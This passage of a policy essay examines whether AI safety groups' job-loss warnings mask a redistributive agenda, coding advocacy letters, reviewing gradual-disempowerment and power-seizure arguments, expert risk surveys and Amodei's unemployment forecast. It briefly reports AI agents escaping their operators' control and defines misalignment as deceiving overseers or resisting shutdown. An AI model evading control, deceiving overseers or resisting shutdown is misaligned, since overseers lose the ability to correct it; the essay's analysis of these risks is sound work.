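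The statement mentions the economy only very briefly but in a prominent position, which appears to have been deliberate. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists economic displacement first among the dangers. None of the signatories was asking for money for the displaced.

FLI's political work follows the same pattern. When the White House proposed in March 2026 that Congress preempt state AI laws, the institute's head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, replied that AI "ravages families, eliminates jobs, and threatens to replace humans wholesale" (Jones (2026), in *Statement*). He demanded that Congress leave the states free to regulate.

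Other groups do this as well. Alliance for Secure AI's *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now* opens by saying that AI is already destabilising the job market, and the alliance asks for transparency, accountability and public engagement. Humans First, which says it speaks for the MAGA base, fears that AI could eliminate livelihoods, but it asked for compulsory testing and government approval of dangerous systems before release in a letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

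These documents use fear of unemployment to help argue for rules about dangerous AI models, but they offer nothing specific to laid-off workers. Critics could fairly complain about that, though it is nearly the reverse of their usual complaint that fear of catastrophe is used to promote redistribution. If either concern is a pretext here, it is more likely to be the one about jobs. The omission may also be innocent, because a group that thinks one prohibition would deal with several dangers doesn't need a separate policy for each.

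### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's broadest programme, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. FLI released it in March with 33 principles in five groups, and by late 2026 more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed it. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors and companions and then in most jobs.

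Two of the 33 principles bear directly on income or work. One, "Shared Prosperity", says in a single sentence that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly". The other says that decisions about AI's role in changing work and society need democratic support, and that neither companies nor governments should impose them by decree. Several neighbouring principles would suit a conservative, since they rule out bailouts for AI companies, monopolies that endanger entrepreneurship, and AI that takes the place of family or church.

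"Shared broadly" could mean a basic income or the cheap products that Andreessen expects from competition, so he could sign that sentence. This vagueness helps explain why both Steve Bannon and the American Federation of Teachers signed. Signatories also only had to agree with "the spirit" of the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, evidently thought FLI's declaration contained too little about work, so it published a supplement that calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and adds eight policies of its own. The first is stronger labour rights and wider collective bargaining. Others include limits on harmful uses of AI at work, a training system built around workers, and a voice for workers in AI research. These policies are specific and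 recognisably left-wing, or at least pro-union, but they are the AFL-CIO's, so a critic who quotes them as the programme of AI safety organisations is misattributing them.

### Two letters to Congress

The document that best supports the critics' case is a letter that unions and their allies sent to Congress in the spring of 2026. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, and published the text and signatories in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). ARI and Encode AI, an advocacy group founded by students, were among the first 40 organisations to sign. FLI added its name after Congress had received the letter, by 7 May.

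Nearly everything the signatories say concerns work. They say that AI in the workplace threatens workers' rights, privacy and economic stability, and that "power imbalances" in the labour market make this worse. They want a federal law that sets minimum protections for workers and lets states go further. They praise bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labour data, and urge the House Democrats' commission to listen to members who know about labour protection. They also accuse the Trump administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs".

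Three organisations that campaign on AI safety signed a partisan-sounding letter whose main demand is worker protection. For FLI, this was a move to the left in content as well as tone. In March 2025 it had asked a Republican White House for job statistics, and 14 months later it was endorsing federal labour rules alongside unions and progressive groups.

The letter has limits as evidence, though. Its demands do not include a basic income, a tax on AI use or a public stake. It does not mention extinction or loss of control, so nobody was using those dangers to win support for the labour demands. Signing a letter also takes less commitment than writing one. Unions drafted this one to suit themselves, and the safety groups may have signed mainly for its opposition to preemption, which they share.

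A second letter shows what the organisations ask for when they write the list of demands themselves. On 16 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their operators' control, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, 20 organisations in all, wrote to the leaders of the Senate to set out the minimum they would expect of a federal law. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine advanced models, and states to stay free to pass stricter laws.

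ARI, FLI, Encode AI and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety all signed. Jobs and inequality do not appear in what they signed. The signatories also mention further measures that deserve attention, such as protection for whistleblowers and safer chatbots for children, but these don't mention workers either. Economic Security Project Action also signed, and its sister organisation campaigns for a guaranteed income, so at least one signatory had a redistributive policy to suggest.

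Groups whose real aim was redistribution would probably have tried to include some of it in their minimum terms. They could also have left it out as a precaution, since Republicans control the Senate and Thune was one of the letter's two addressees. But a demand that a group drops whenever it might lose votes does not look like the purpose of the whole campaign.

### Groups that want a halt, and groups that fight elections

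The organisations most worried about extinction ask for the least on jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train AI and set up inspections of the chips. MIRI's Malo Bourgon later signed the Senate letter in his own name. PauseAI, a network of volunteer protesters, campaigned in 2025 for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems. Its website listed job losses and inequality among the dangers of AI, but proposed the same pause as the remedy. ControlAI, a British campaign group that lobbies legislators, wanted a ban on superintelligence.

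These are the groups that critics most often call doomers. Like most of what Sacks listed on the podcast, their proposals would give the state large new powers but would not move income from owners to workers, though investors would lose the profits they could have made from banned systems.

Campaign groups that appeared for the 2026 elections are harder to classify. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter on 7 October saying they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. The word "progressive" in the headline is not enough to code the letter as "left-wing". The demand for safety regulations is not enough to code it as "no social policy" either, because people use "safety" for rules on workplace AI as well as for tests of dangerous models. The table includes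 a document only if the coder has its actual list of demands, so this letter is not in it.

A super PAC with a similar name, Guardrails Alliance, announced on the same day that it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and one Democrat running for the House, all backed by the AI industry's own super PAC (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). A website in the group's name lists "union members worried about their jobs" among its supporters, but its pledge is to help candidates who will pass AI safety rules (Guardrails Alliance, *Who we are*).

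### The companies propose more redistribution

Written proposals for redistribution are easier to find at the companies. When Amodei warned about unemployment in May 2025, he also suggested a token tax, under which perhaps 3% of the revenue each time a customer paid to use a model would go to the government for redistribution. That October Anthropic published a list of policy ideas, many from outside economists, grouped by how badly AI might disrupt work. It thought training grants and tax incentives for employers who retrain their staff would make sense in nearly any case. If the disruption was moderate, governments could add aid for displaced workers and taxes on computing power or tokens. For the fastest changes, the list included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic offered these as ideas to study and did not commit itself to them.

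OpenAI followed in April 2026 with proposals that included a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, a shift of taxation from wages towards capital, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay.

In content, this is well to the left of anything that FLI, ARI or the Center for AI Safety asked for in the documents described here. The nonprofits' specific requests went no further than measurement, retraining and worker protection, and for worker protection they signed a text that others had written. The companies discussed redistribution and public ownership, the two kinds of proposal that move the most money. Senator Sanders's public fund is a similar proposal, although its half share is much larger than the companies had in mind.

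OpenAI is probably not more socialist than the Economic Policy Institute. A company risks little by putting an idea in a discussion paper until somebody turns it into a bill, and a promise to share profits later may make voters less keen on rules that bind now. Investors in AI also have an interest in showing that mass automation could end well. The comparison is still awkward for the critics. If proposals for redistribution reveal a left-wing agenda, the strongest evidence of that agenda comes from firms racing to build AI. Sacks's theory that fear of job loss comes from a network of charities does not explain this.

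### The coded documents

The table covers eight documents from nonprofits. A dash means that the document contains nothing of that sort.

| Document | Harm named | Demand on jobs or wealth | Kind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, 2023 | Automation of all jobs | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | Unclear | 1 of 4 questions, 1 of 7 measures |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement, 2023 | – | – | – | None |
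| Van Beek for FLI, March 2025 | Loss of whole job categories | Job-loss tracking by state | Measurement | 1 of 11 recommendations |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2025 | Millions of jobs lost, more created | Vocational training, training for federal staff | Retraining | 2 of 26 recommendations |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Economic obsolescence | – | – | A few words of context |
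| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Replacement in most jobs | Broadly shared prosperity, democratic say over changes to work | Unclear | 2 of 33 principles |
| Economic Policy Institute and others, spring 2026 (FLI, ARI and Encode AI signed) | Lost rights, discrimination, insecurity | Federal baseline of labour protection | Worker protection | Nearly all |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, September 2026 | – | – | – | None |

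No document in the table contains a specific demand for redistribution or public ownership. This partly reflects the selection of well-known texts. Someone who read every blog post and interview by the same organisations would probably find an employee who favours a basic income, but an organisation's agenda consists of the positions it puts its name to and repeats.

### Where careful coders would disagree

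Suppose two people code the eight documents for whether each contains a social-policy demand. A strict coder counts only documents that name a policy, and finds three, which are the two submissions of March 2025 and the labour letter. A looser coder also counts stated goals, and so adds the pause letter, which mentions institutions, and the declaration, which mentions shared prosperity. The coders agree on six of the eight documents, or 75%.

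This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who guessed would also often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by its maximum possible value, which is one minus the chance agreement. Here the strict coder says yes 3/8 of the time and the looser one 5/8. By chance they would both say yes in 15/64 of cases and both say no in another 15/64, for a total of 0.47. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Researchers usually call that moderate. Eight documents are too few for a precise figure, but the result is a good reason not to treat the yes-or-no count as a fact.

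The two coders would agree more closely about redistribution. The strict coder would find none, and the looser one would find at most the single sentence on shared prosperity.

They would also disagree about antitrust. Van Beek asked for strict enforcement against AI monopolies, and the declaration opposes such monopolies. Breaking up a dominant firm may spread wealth, so a coder could reasonably count it as a demand about inequality, which would raise FLI's total in the 2025 submission from one recommendation to two. But Van Beek mainly argues that concentration makes it easier for an AI system or a rival power to escape the government's control. The code therefore depends on whether the coder goes by a measure's effect or its author's stated reason. The training of federal employees raises the same problem, because ARI wanted it to make agencies work better and did not mention saving jobs.

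Coders must also decide how to count letters that an organisation signed but did not write. Those who treat a signed letter as fully the signatory's own will conclude that FLI now campaigns for labour law, while those who give full weight only to what an organisation writes itself will conclude that FLI asks for statistics and a vague sharing of prosperity. A sensible compromise is to record the two in separate columns, because the difference between them is informative. If FLI drafts its own labour demands next year, the critics' case will be stronger.

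The largest disagreement would be over the ban on superintelligence. Dawn quotes Max Tegmark, FLI's president, telling reporters that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". If he is right, the ban would protect more jobs than any labour law in history, and a coder who had counted none of the superintelligence statement as social policy could count all of it. Most people would find that perverse, since the ban is also meant to prevent extinction and its supporters would want it even with full employment. But the two purposes are hard to separate if losing their work is one way people lose control.

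## Testing the link from unemployment and inequality to catastrophe

If people can lose control by losing their work, an organisation that fears loss of control has its own reason to campaign on jobs. Four arguments support treating unemployment and inequality as severe risks of AI. Institutions may stop serving people they no longer need. Concentrated wealth may help somebody seize power. An economic shock may leave a society less able to handle other dangers. Mass unemployment may be a catastrophe even if nothing worse follows. These arguments rest on different premises and support different policies, so a critic who refutes one must still answer the others.

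### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their institutions without any AI system rebelling. It observes that economies and states mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying, because no economy, bureaucracy or army has ever run without human work, and a government that ruins its population loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution without it.

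Their argument reduces to five premises:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will be able to do most of that work better or more cheaply, and competition will push states and firms to use it.
3. As states and firms need people less, people lose bargaining power and their unintended influence.
4. Votes, laws and culture will not make up for the loss, because money buys influence over all of them.
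5. The loss will be nearly impossible to reverse.

If all five hold, people can no longer direct resources or affect decisions. In the worst case, they also can't afford food and land that AI-run businesses can put to more profitable use. This would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

There is good evidence for the first premise. American workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Most people have money to spend because their work is useful to somebody. States that needed educated workers and large armies had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. By contrast, "rentier states", which rely on revenue from oil or similar sources, need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

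But dependence on citizens cannot be the whole explanation. Norway grew rich on oil without neglecting its people, probably because it was already a stable democracy when production began. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its offices and police its streets. There is no historical example of a state that needed hardly any of its people, so we can't check how such a state would treat them.

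*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), named after the "resource curse" of oil states, makes a similar argument. It describes how the change might begin inside large companies. In its hypothetical example, an AI system in 2030 does a junior employee's job faster and better for $10,000 a year. Most firms would first hire fewer graduates, then none, and would lay people off when a recession gave them an excuse. Better systems would then replace managers, and eventually executives. Drago and Laine call this whole process "pyramid replacement". They admit that regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical investors could slow it, and that jobs which depend on prestige or personal contact may last longer.

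They mainly fear what powerful people will do once they don't need anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that much of the power may pass to AI systems, because nobody can supervise so much fast and complicated work. Neither argument is mainly about the gap between rich and poor. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, includes a note explaining to readers who had misunderstood this that the main worry is a weaker incentive to care about humans at all. A society could therefore share its income equally and still lose control of its future.

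The fourth premise is probably the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. But many governments did tax and restrict smoking, so the example also shows that voters and officials can defeat a rich industry, though slowly.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that accounts of gradual decline include the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People are passive in these accounts, although workers and voters have often fought over new technology. The letters and declarations that unions and safety groups signed in 2026 support his objection, since organised opposition began while most people still had jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect some opposition, but think companies that replace workers will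 have ever more money to overcome it. If they are right, it follows that people should act while their labour still gives them leverage, even though that conclusion is convenient for campaigners.

### A worked example with taxes

The numbers below are illustrative. An economy produces 100 units of output, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The state taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. AI then doubles output, while workers' share falls from 60% to 30%.

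| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour income | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 140 |
| Tax on labour (30%) | 18 | 18 |
| Tax on capital (15%) | 6 | 21 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 39 |
| Part of revenue that comes from labour | 75% | 46% |

The state is much richer and depends less on its workers. Workers as a group earn the same as before, so this can happen without anyone becoming poorer.

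If *s* is labour's share of output, the fraction of tax revenue that comes from labour is 0.30*s* / (0.30*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*)). The size of the economy cancels out, so growth alone does not make the state depend less on workers. At these tax rates, capital becomes the larger source of revenue once labour's share of output falls below one third.

Whether the state gets richer does depend on growth. If labour's share had halved while output stayed at 100, revenue would have fallen from 24 to 19.5. Output would have had to grow by about 23% to keep revenue at 24. People who predict a collapse in tax revenue are therefore making different assumptions about growth from people who predict a rich, indifferent state.

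The example leaves out several things. Workers also pay taxes when they spend, and many own shares through their pensions, so some capital income is theirs. Companies can move profits abroad, which could leave a country with no AI industry poorer and no less dependent on its workers. Tax rates would probably change too. The most important omission is power. The example includes no elections, courts or soldiers, and it doesn't prove that a government with less need for workers' taxes would treat them worse. It only illustrates how one reason for treating them well could weaken during a boom, when few people would be watching for problems.

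### Concentrated wealth and the seizure of power

A deliberate seizure of power takes fewer steps than gradual disempowerment. AI first makes a few people or companies extremely rich, and they use the money to gain control over AI systems, politicians or armed forces. AI then replaces the people who could have refused to cooperate, and the remaining checks fail.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers a scenario in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy so radically that democratic institutions break. The closest precedent he finds for this is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He presents the scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences, and thinks a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom is also possible.

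The claim about refusal is the strongest part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. Those people can disobey, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A ruler with reliable AI surveillance and autonomous weapons has much less to fear from them or from a crowd in the street.

The link from wealth to a coup is weaker. A general with modest savings and control over an automated army is more dangerous than a billionaire who owns supermarkets. Control over powerful AI seems to matter more than wealth in general, although wealth helps people get that control. Unemployment adds to the danger mainly because people without jobs can't strike. A coup could also happen at full employment, so anyone who fears one should worry first about who controls the AI systems and second about how income is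 distributed.

### Economic shock and other dangers

According to the resilience argument, unemployment makes other disasters worse. A government struggling with millions of angry, impoverished citizens has less money, attention and public trust for handling a pandemic, a cyberattack or an AI system that has escaped control.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* includes a scenario of this kind in its account of accumulative catastrophe. Jedlička summarises it as a convergence of manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. Each harm weakens society a little, until an event that society could once have survived sets off a collapse. Economic destabilisation is only one of the five harms, so preventing it would help but would not be enough.

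History partly supports this argument. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power, but American democracy survived even though about a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. High unemployment seems to raise the risk of political breakdown where institutions are already fragile. But national breakdown is still far from a permanent loss for all humanity. West Germany was a democracy within two decades of Hitler taking power.

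Jedlička's objection applies differently here, because public resistance might stop a gradual slide into powerlessness but could also become the violent conflict that weakens a society. He thinks the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which depositors who believe a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expect to lose their careers might similarly stop training, spending or trusting the government.

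Anyone who relies on the resilience argument therefore has reason to be careful with alarming forecasts and to fear unrest over automation. Some strategists have instead proposed using that unrest to win a ban on superintelligence.

### Mass unemployment as a catastrophe in itself

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that safety researchers have focused too narrowly on misuse and existential risk. It suggests that the greatest immediate risk may be damage to people's livelihoods and to their control over their working lives. The paper cites Kulveit and colleagues on the loss of human influence, but most of its case does not depend on extinction or permanent disempowerment.

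Part of that case concerns people who still have jobs. Economists generally assume that people keep a fairly steady standard of living by borrowing when their income is low and saving when it is high. To do this, people need some idea of what they will earn later. If AI makes careers unpredictable, workers will spend less and save more as a precaution, even if they are never laid off. Hazra and colleagues add that automation may outpace people's ability to retrain, and that owners of capital will keep most of the gains.

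They recommend support for displaced workers, stronger representation of workers' interests, and payment for artists and writers whose work companies use to train models. They also want better methods of detecting AI-generated content, and broad participation in policymaking so that companies don't capture it. They call their approach "pro-worker" and say openly that they want economic justice. These proposals are left-wing, and they are the best academic example a critic could choose.

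The paper is less useful as evidence of what the AI safety movement wanted all along, because Hazra and colleagues wrote it in the belief that the movement was neglecting labour. Some of their recommendations also go beyond the argument from unemployment. Labelling AI-generated pictures, for example, would not support people who lose their jobs. They also complain that ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers in 14 of 15 political tests, an example Sacks might have used too.

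It is hard to say when unemployment becomes a catastrophe, because there is no agreed threshold. An unemployment rate of 20%, the top of Amodei's range, would be close to Depression levels, but its effects would depend on how long it lasted and what support people received. Calling it a catastrophe is therefore partly a judgement about how bad such suffering is, and people can make that judgement whether or not they care about Bostrom's future generations.

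### Misaligned AI is a separate problem

Redistribution would not fix misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, as when it deceives its overseers or resists shutdown. Misalignment could occur in an economy with full employment, and systems that follow their owners' instructions perfectly could still put everybody out of work.

Kulveit and colleagues agree. They say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not prevent gradual disempowerment, because every system could do as its user asked while the institutions around it drifted away from what people want. They present gradual disempowerment as an additional problem. A group that already works on misaligned AI may reasonably take it up, but must argue for it separately and cannot justify its urgency by pointing to the threat of a rogue superintelligence.

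The two problems do share one cause, which is the commercial pressure that removes both jobs and oversight. Close human supervision is slow and expensive, so companies that give AI systems more authority may outcompete companies that don't. This is a reason to require human supervision of important decisions, which would preserve a few jobs as a side effect, but it isn't a reason to pay people who have lost their jobs.

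### If wages rise

Drago and Laine counter forecasts of rising wages, such as Andreessen's, with modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the last tasks. In another of their scenarios, AI remains unable to do some work, and wages fall sharply but later recover. A simplified graph by Kulveit and colleagues, based on such simulations, shows wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete. A few years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against a later collapse.

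Drago and Laine also list three reasons for pessimism from the researcher Matthew Barnett. Machines could add so much labour that extra workers, human or artificial, become worth little compared with capital. A growing share of output could go to land, which is scarce. AI systems do not need food, so they could compete for work at wages too low to keep a person alive.

Suppose the optimists are right, and workers in the tax example see their total income rise from 60 to 80 while output doubles. Without mass unemployment, the arguments from resilience and direct harm lose most of their force. But labour's share of output still falls from 60% to 40%, and its share of tax revenue falls from 75% to 57%. The state would therefore depend less on workers for revenue, even though they were a third richer. Higher wages are a good answer to the worry about poverty, but they only partly answer the argument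 made by Kulveit and colleagues.

### If the remedy strengthens the state

Kulveit and colleagues share much of Sacks's worry about government control through AI. They warn that redistribution through the state could leave people even more exposed, because the government could use the payments they live on to pressure them, and they would no longer have leverage over it.

In the tax example, if the state doubles its tax on capital to 30% to pay for a basic income, revenue rises from 39 to 60, but the share that comes from labour falls to 30%. Workers have more to spend, but the state relies even less on taxing their work.

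The main proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument regard a bigger welfare state as risky, which weakens the criticism that the argument is an excuse for one. It also makes the argument harder for campaigners to cite in support of a basic income. They could answer that poverty weakens people too, and that some payments are safer than others. A government can less easily use a dividend that citizens receive by right, as in Alaska, as a threat than a benefit that officials can withdraw. But legislatures can change such rights, so some danger remains.

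Drago and Laine try to avoid the problem by keeping economic power out of the state's hands. They want technology that protects the world against AI-enabled attacks without central control, partly because such attacks give governments a reason to centralise. They also want stronger democratic institutions, and AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them and that individual users eventually control. A libertarian could support much of this programme, and a socialist might think it relies too much on markets.

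### Which policies follow

The arguments justify different policies. The table shows which policies follow fairly directly from them and which also require a judgement about what is fair or worth the cost.

| Argument | Follows fairly directly | Needs a further judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions stop needing people | Measures of human influence; wider control over AI; stronger democratic checks | A basic income or large public stake, which could increase dependence on the state |
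| Wealth helps somebody seize power | Antitrust enforcement; limits on automated police and armies | Higher taxes on wealth that has nothing to do with AI |
| Economic shock weakens resilience | Job-loss reporting; emergency income support | Permanent redistribution after the shock has passed |
| Mass unemployment is itself a catastrophe | Income support; retraining where other jobs exist | How much to pay, and how much growth to give up |

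Job-loss reporting has the best support. It is cheap and would help people see whether three of the four dangers were developing. It would help less with detecting a seizure of power, which need not involve layoffs. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 request for job-loss tracking in each state and the Hawley-Warner bill were therefore reasonable responses to the risk. Kulveit and colleagues would also track other statistics, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

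The case for large transfers requires more than a risk of catastrophe, though campaigners often don't acknowledge this. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, which announces a research agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum, moves from concentrated wealth, lost tax revenue and weaker bargaining power to reforms of taxation, redistribution and corporate governance. Critics can fairly cite it as evidence that people around effective altruism are interested in redistribution. The reforms might be wise, but the risk alone does not determine who should pay or how equal the result should be, and people with different politics can disagree on those questions even if they accept every premise about the danger.

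Emergency support requires the smallest extra judgement, because most people on the right also accept some help for people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Senator Sanders's public fund requires a much larger judgement.

### How specialists classify the risk

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists 1,725 risks that researchers collected from 74 earlier frameworks. They sorted most of these risks into 24 subdomains within seven domains. The domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm has one subdomain for job losses, worse jobs and growing inequality, and another for the concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits. Loss of human agency comes under human-computer interaction, and misaligned AI comes under failures of AI systems. Gradual disempowerment therefore has no subdomain of its own and overlaps with at least three.

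The repository records risks that other people have written about, so a risk's inclusion doesn't show that it is serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of which risks in the same 24 categories were worst. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

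The table gives the five risks with the highest expected severity if nobody took new measures.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
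| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Inequality and unemployment fell outside the top five, but the experts gave them an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe after pragmatic measures, higher than the 9% they gave misaligned AI. One panellist's reason was that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems".

A campaign headline based on those two figures would be striking but misleading. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to things such as democracy. One expert objected that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for one year, the loss would reach the threshold even in a flourishing society. A million people is less than 1% of the American workforce. An ordinary recession could therefore fall into the same category as a misaligned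 system killing everyone.

Experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, and 66 claimed expertise in inequality and employment. People who specialise in a risk may overestimate it, and Saeri and colleagues note that such experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good generalist forecasters do. The five-year horizon could instead make the estimates too low, because gradual disempowerment might take decades. The study is decent evidence that specialists take unemployment seriously as a risk of AI, but its percentages are weak evidence about existential risk.

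The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious and does not rank labour market impacts against extinction. It puts labour market impacts in a separate category, systemic risks. This supports including jobs in a broad account of AI safety, but not treating layoffs and rogue AI as the same problem.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies, which did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Only 3% acknowledged inequality and unemployment as a risk of AI, and none acknowledged the centralisation of power. Companies have reasons not to advertise these risks, so their silence is only weak evidence that the risks are small.

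### What the two sides disagree about

If concern about AI and jobs were mainly political, optimists and pessimists should disagree mostly about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested something close to this in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair's disagreement depended.

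Of the 2,358 pairs of arguments they compared on employment, only 869 (37%) contradicted each other. In those pairs, 47.8% of the basic disagreements were about what will happen, 37.8% about what causes what, 7.5% about present facts, and only 6.7% about values. Optimists mostly expected automation to move people into better work, or new jobs to replace the old ones, as in the past. Many pessimists thought that pattern would break because AI can also do the mental work that people used to move into.

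One of the pairs was Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expected AI and automation to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether displaced workers would recover without help. They also disagreed about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

Podcast guests are not typical voters, and they may keep their political motives to themselves on air. Koçak and colleagues studied what guests said and make no claim about why they said it. Still, if the dispute were really about socialism, more than 6.7% of the disagreements would probably have been over values. Most of these speakers differ on questions that evidence about jobs and wages could help settle, at least until people choose their answers out of party loyalty.

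## Checking the job-loss and inequality warnings against the evidence

If the two sides mostly disagree about what AI will do to jobs, checking their forecasts as the predicted dates arrive should settle some of the argument. Critics attack Dario Amodei's forecast more than any other, and they often misquote it.

### What Amodei forecast

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published the forecast on 28 May 2025. Amodei said in an interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He did not give a probability.

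The misquotations exaggerate the claim. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Some journalists, including Rogelberg (2026) in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, have dropped the words "entry-level". On the podcast, Sacks also left out those words and shortened the period to two years.

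These changes matter because entry-level jobs are only a fraction of white-collar jobs. A chart in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts American white-collar employment at about 31.9 million. Half of that would be about 16 million jobs, and half of the entry-level jobs would be far fewer.

The correct version also has a weakness, because Amodei's upper figure of 20% unemployment seems to require heavy losses among experienced or manual workers as well as entry-level office staff. In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans, or 4% of the labour force, were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). A rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work, and 20% nearly 28 million more. On this count, losing half of all office jobs would not be enough to reach 20%, so losing half of the entry-level ones could not be. Broader definitions of "white-collar"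 narrow the gap but probably don't close it.

### Would such losses need record growth?

The counter-argument associated with Sacks is that job losses on this scale imply unprecedented economic growth. If machines replace workers without reducing total output, output per remaining worker must rise steeply.

Total output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. If unemployment rises from 4% to 20%, the number of people working falls from 96 to 80 per 100 in the labour force. Each worker must then produce 96/80, or 1.2 times as much, just to keep output level. The table gives the yearly productivity growth needed to reach that increase over five years.

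| Yearly growth in output | Unemployment reaches 10% | Unemployment reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 14.1% |

American productivity grew by roughly 3% a year in its best postwar decades. Unemployment of 20% would require about twice that pace even with ordinary growth in output, while 10% would require only slightly more than 3%. The argument is therefore strong against 20% unemployment but weak against 10%.

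Amodei also accepts the premise. One scenario he described to Axios had the economy growing at 10% a year while 20% of people had no jobs. Such growth would be unprecedented, which is a reason to think the scenario unlikely, but the scenario already assumes it, so there is no contradiction. Unemployment can also soar without growth, as it did in the early 1930s, when spending and output collapsed together. Something similar could happen if laid-off office workers stopped spending.

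The argument is most useful for testing whether AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. If it were doing so without a slump, productivity should be rising unusually fast.

### Softer forecasts, then harder ones

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei was still forecasting severe disruption. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*).

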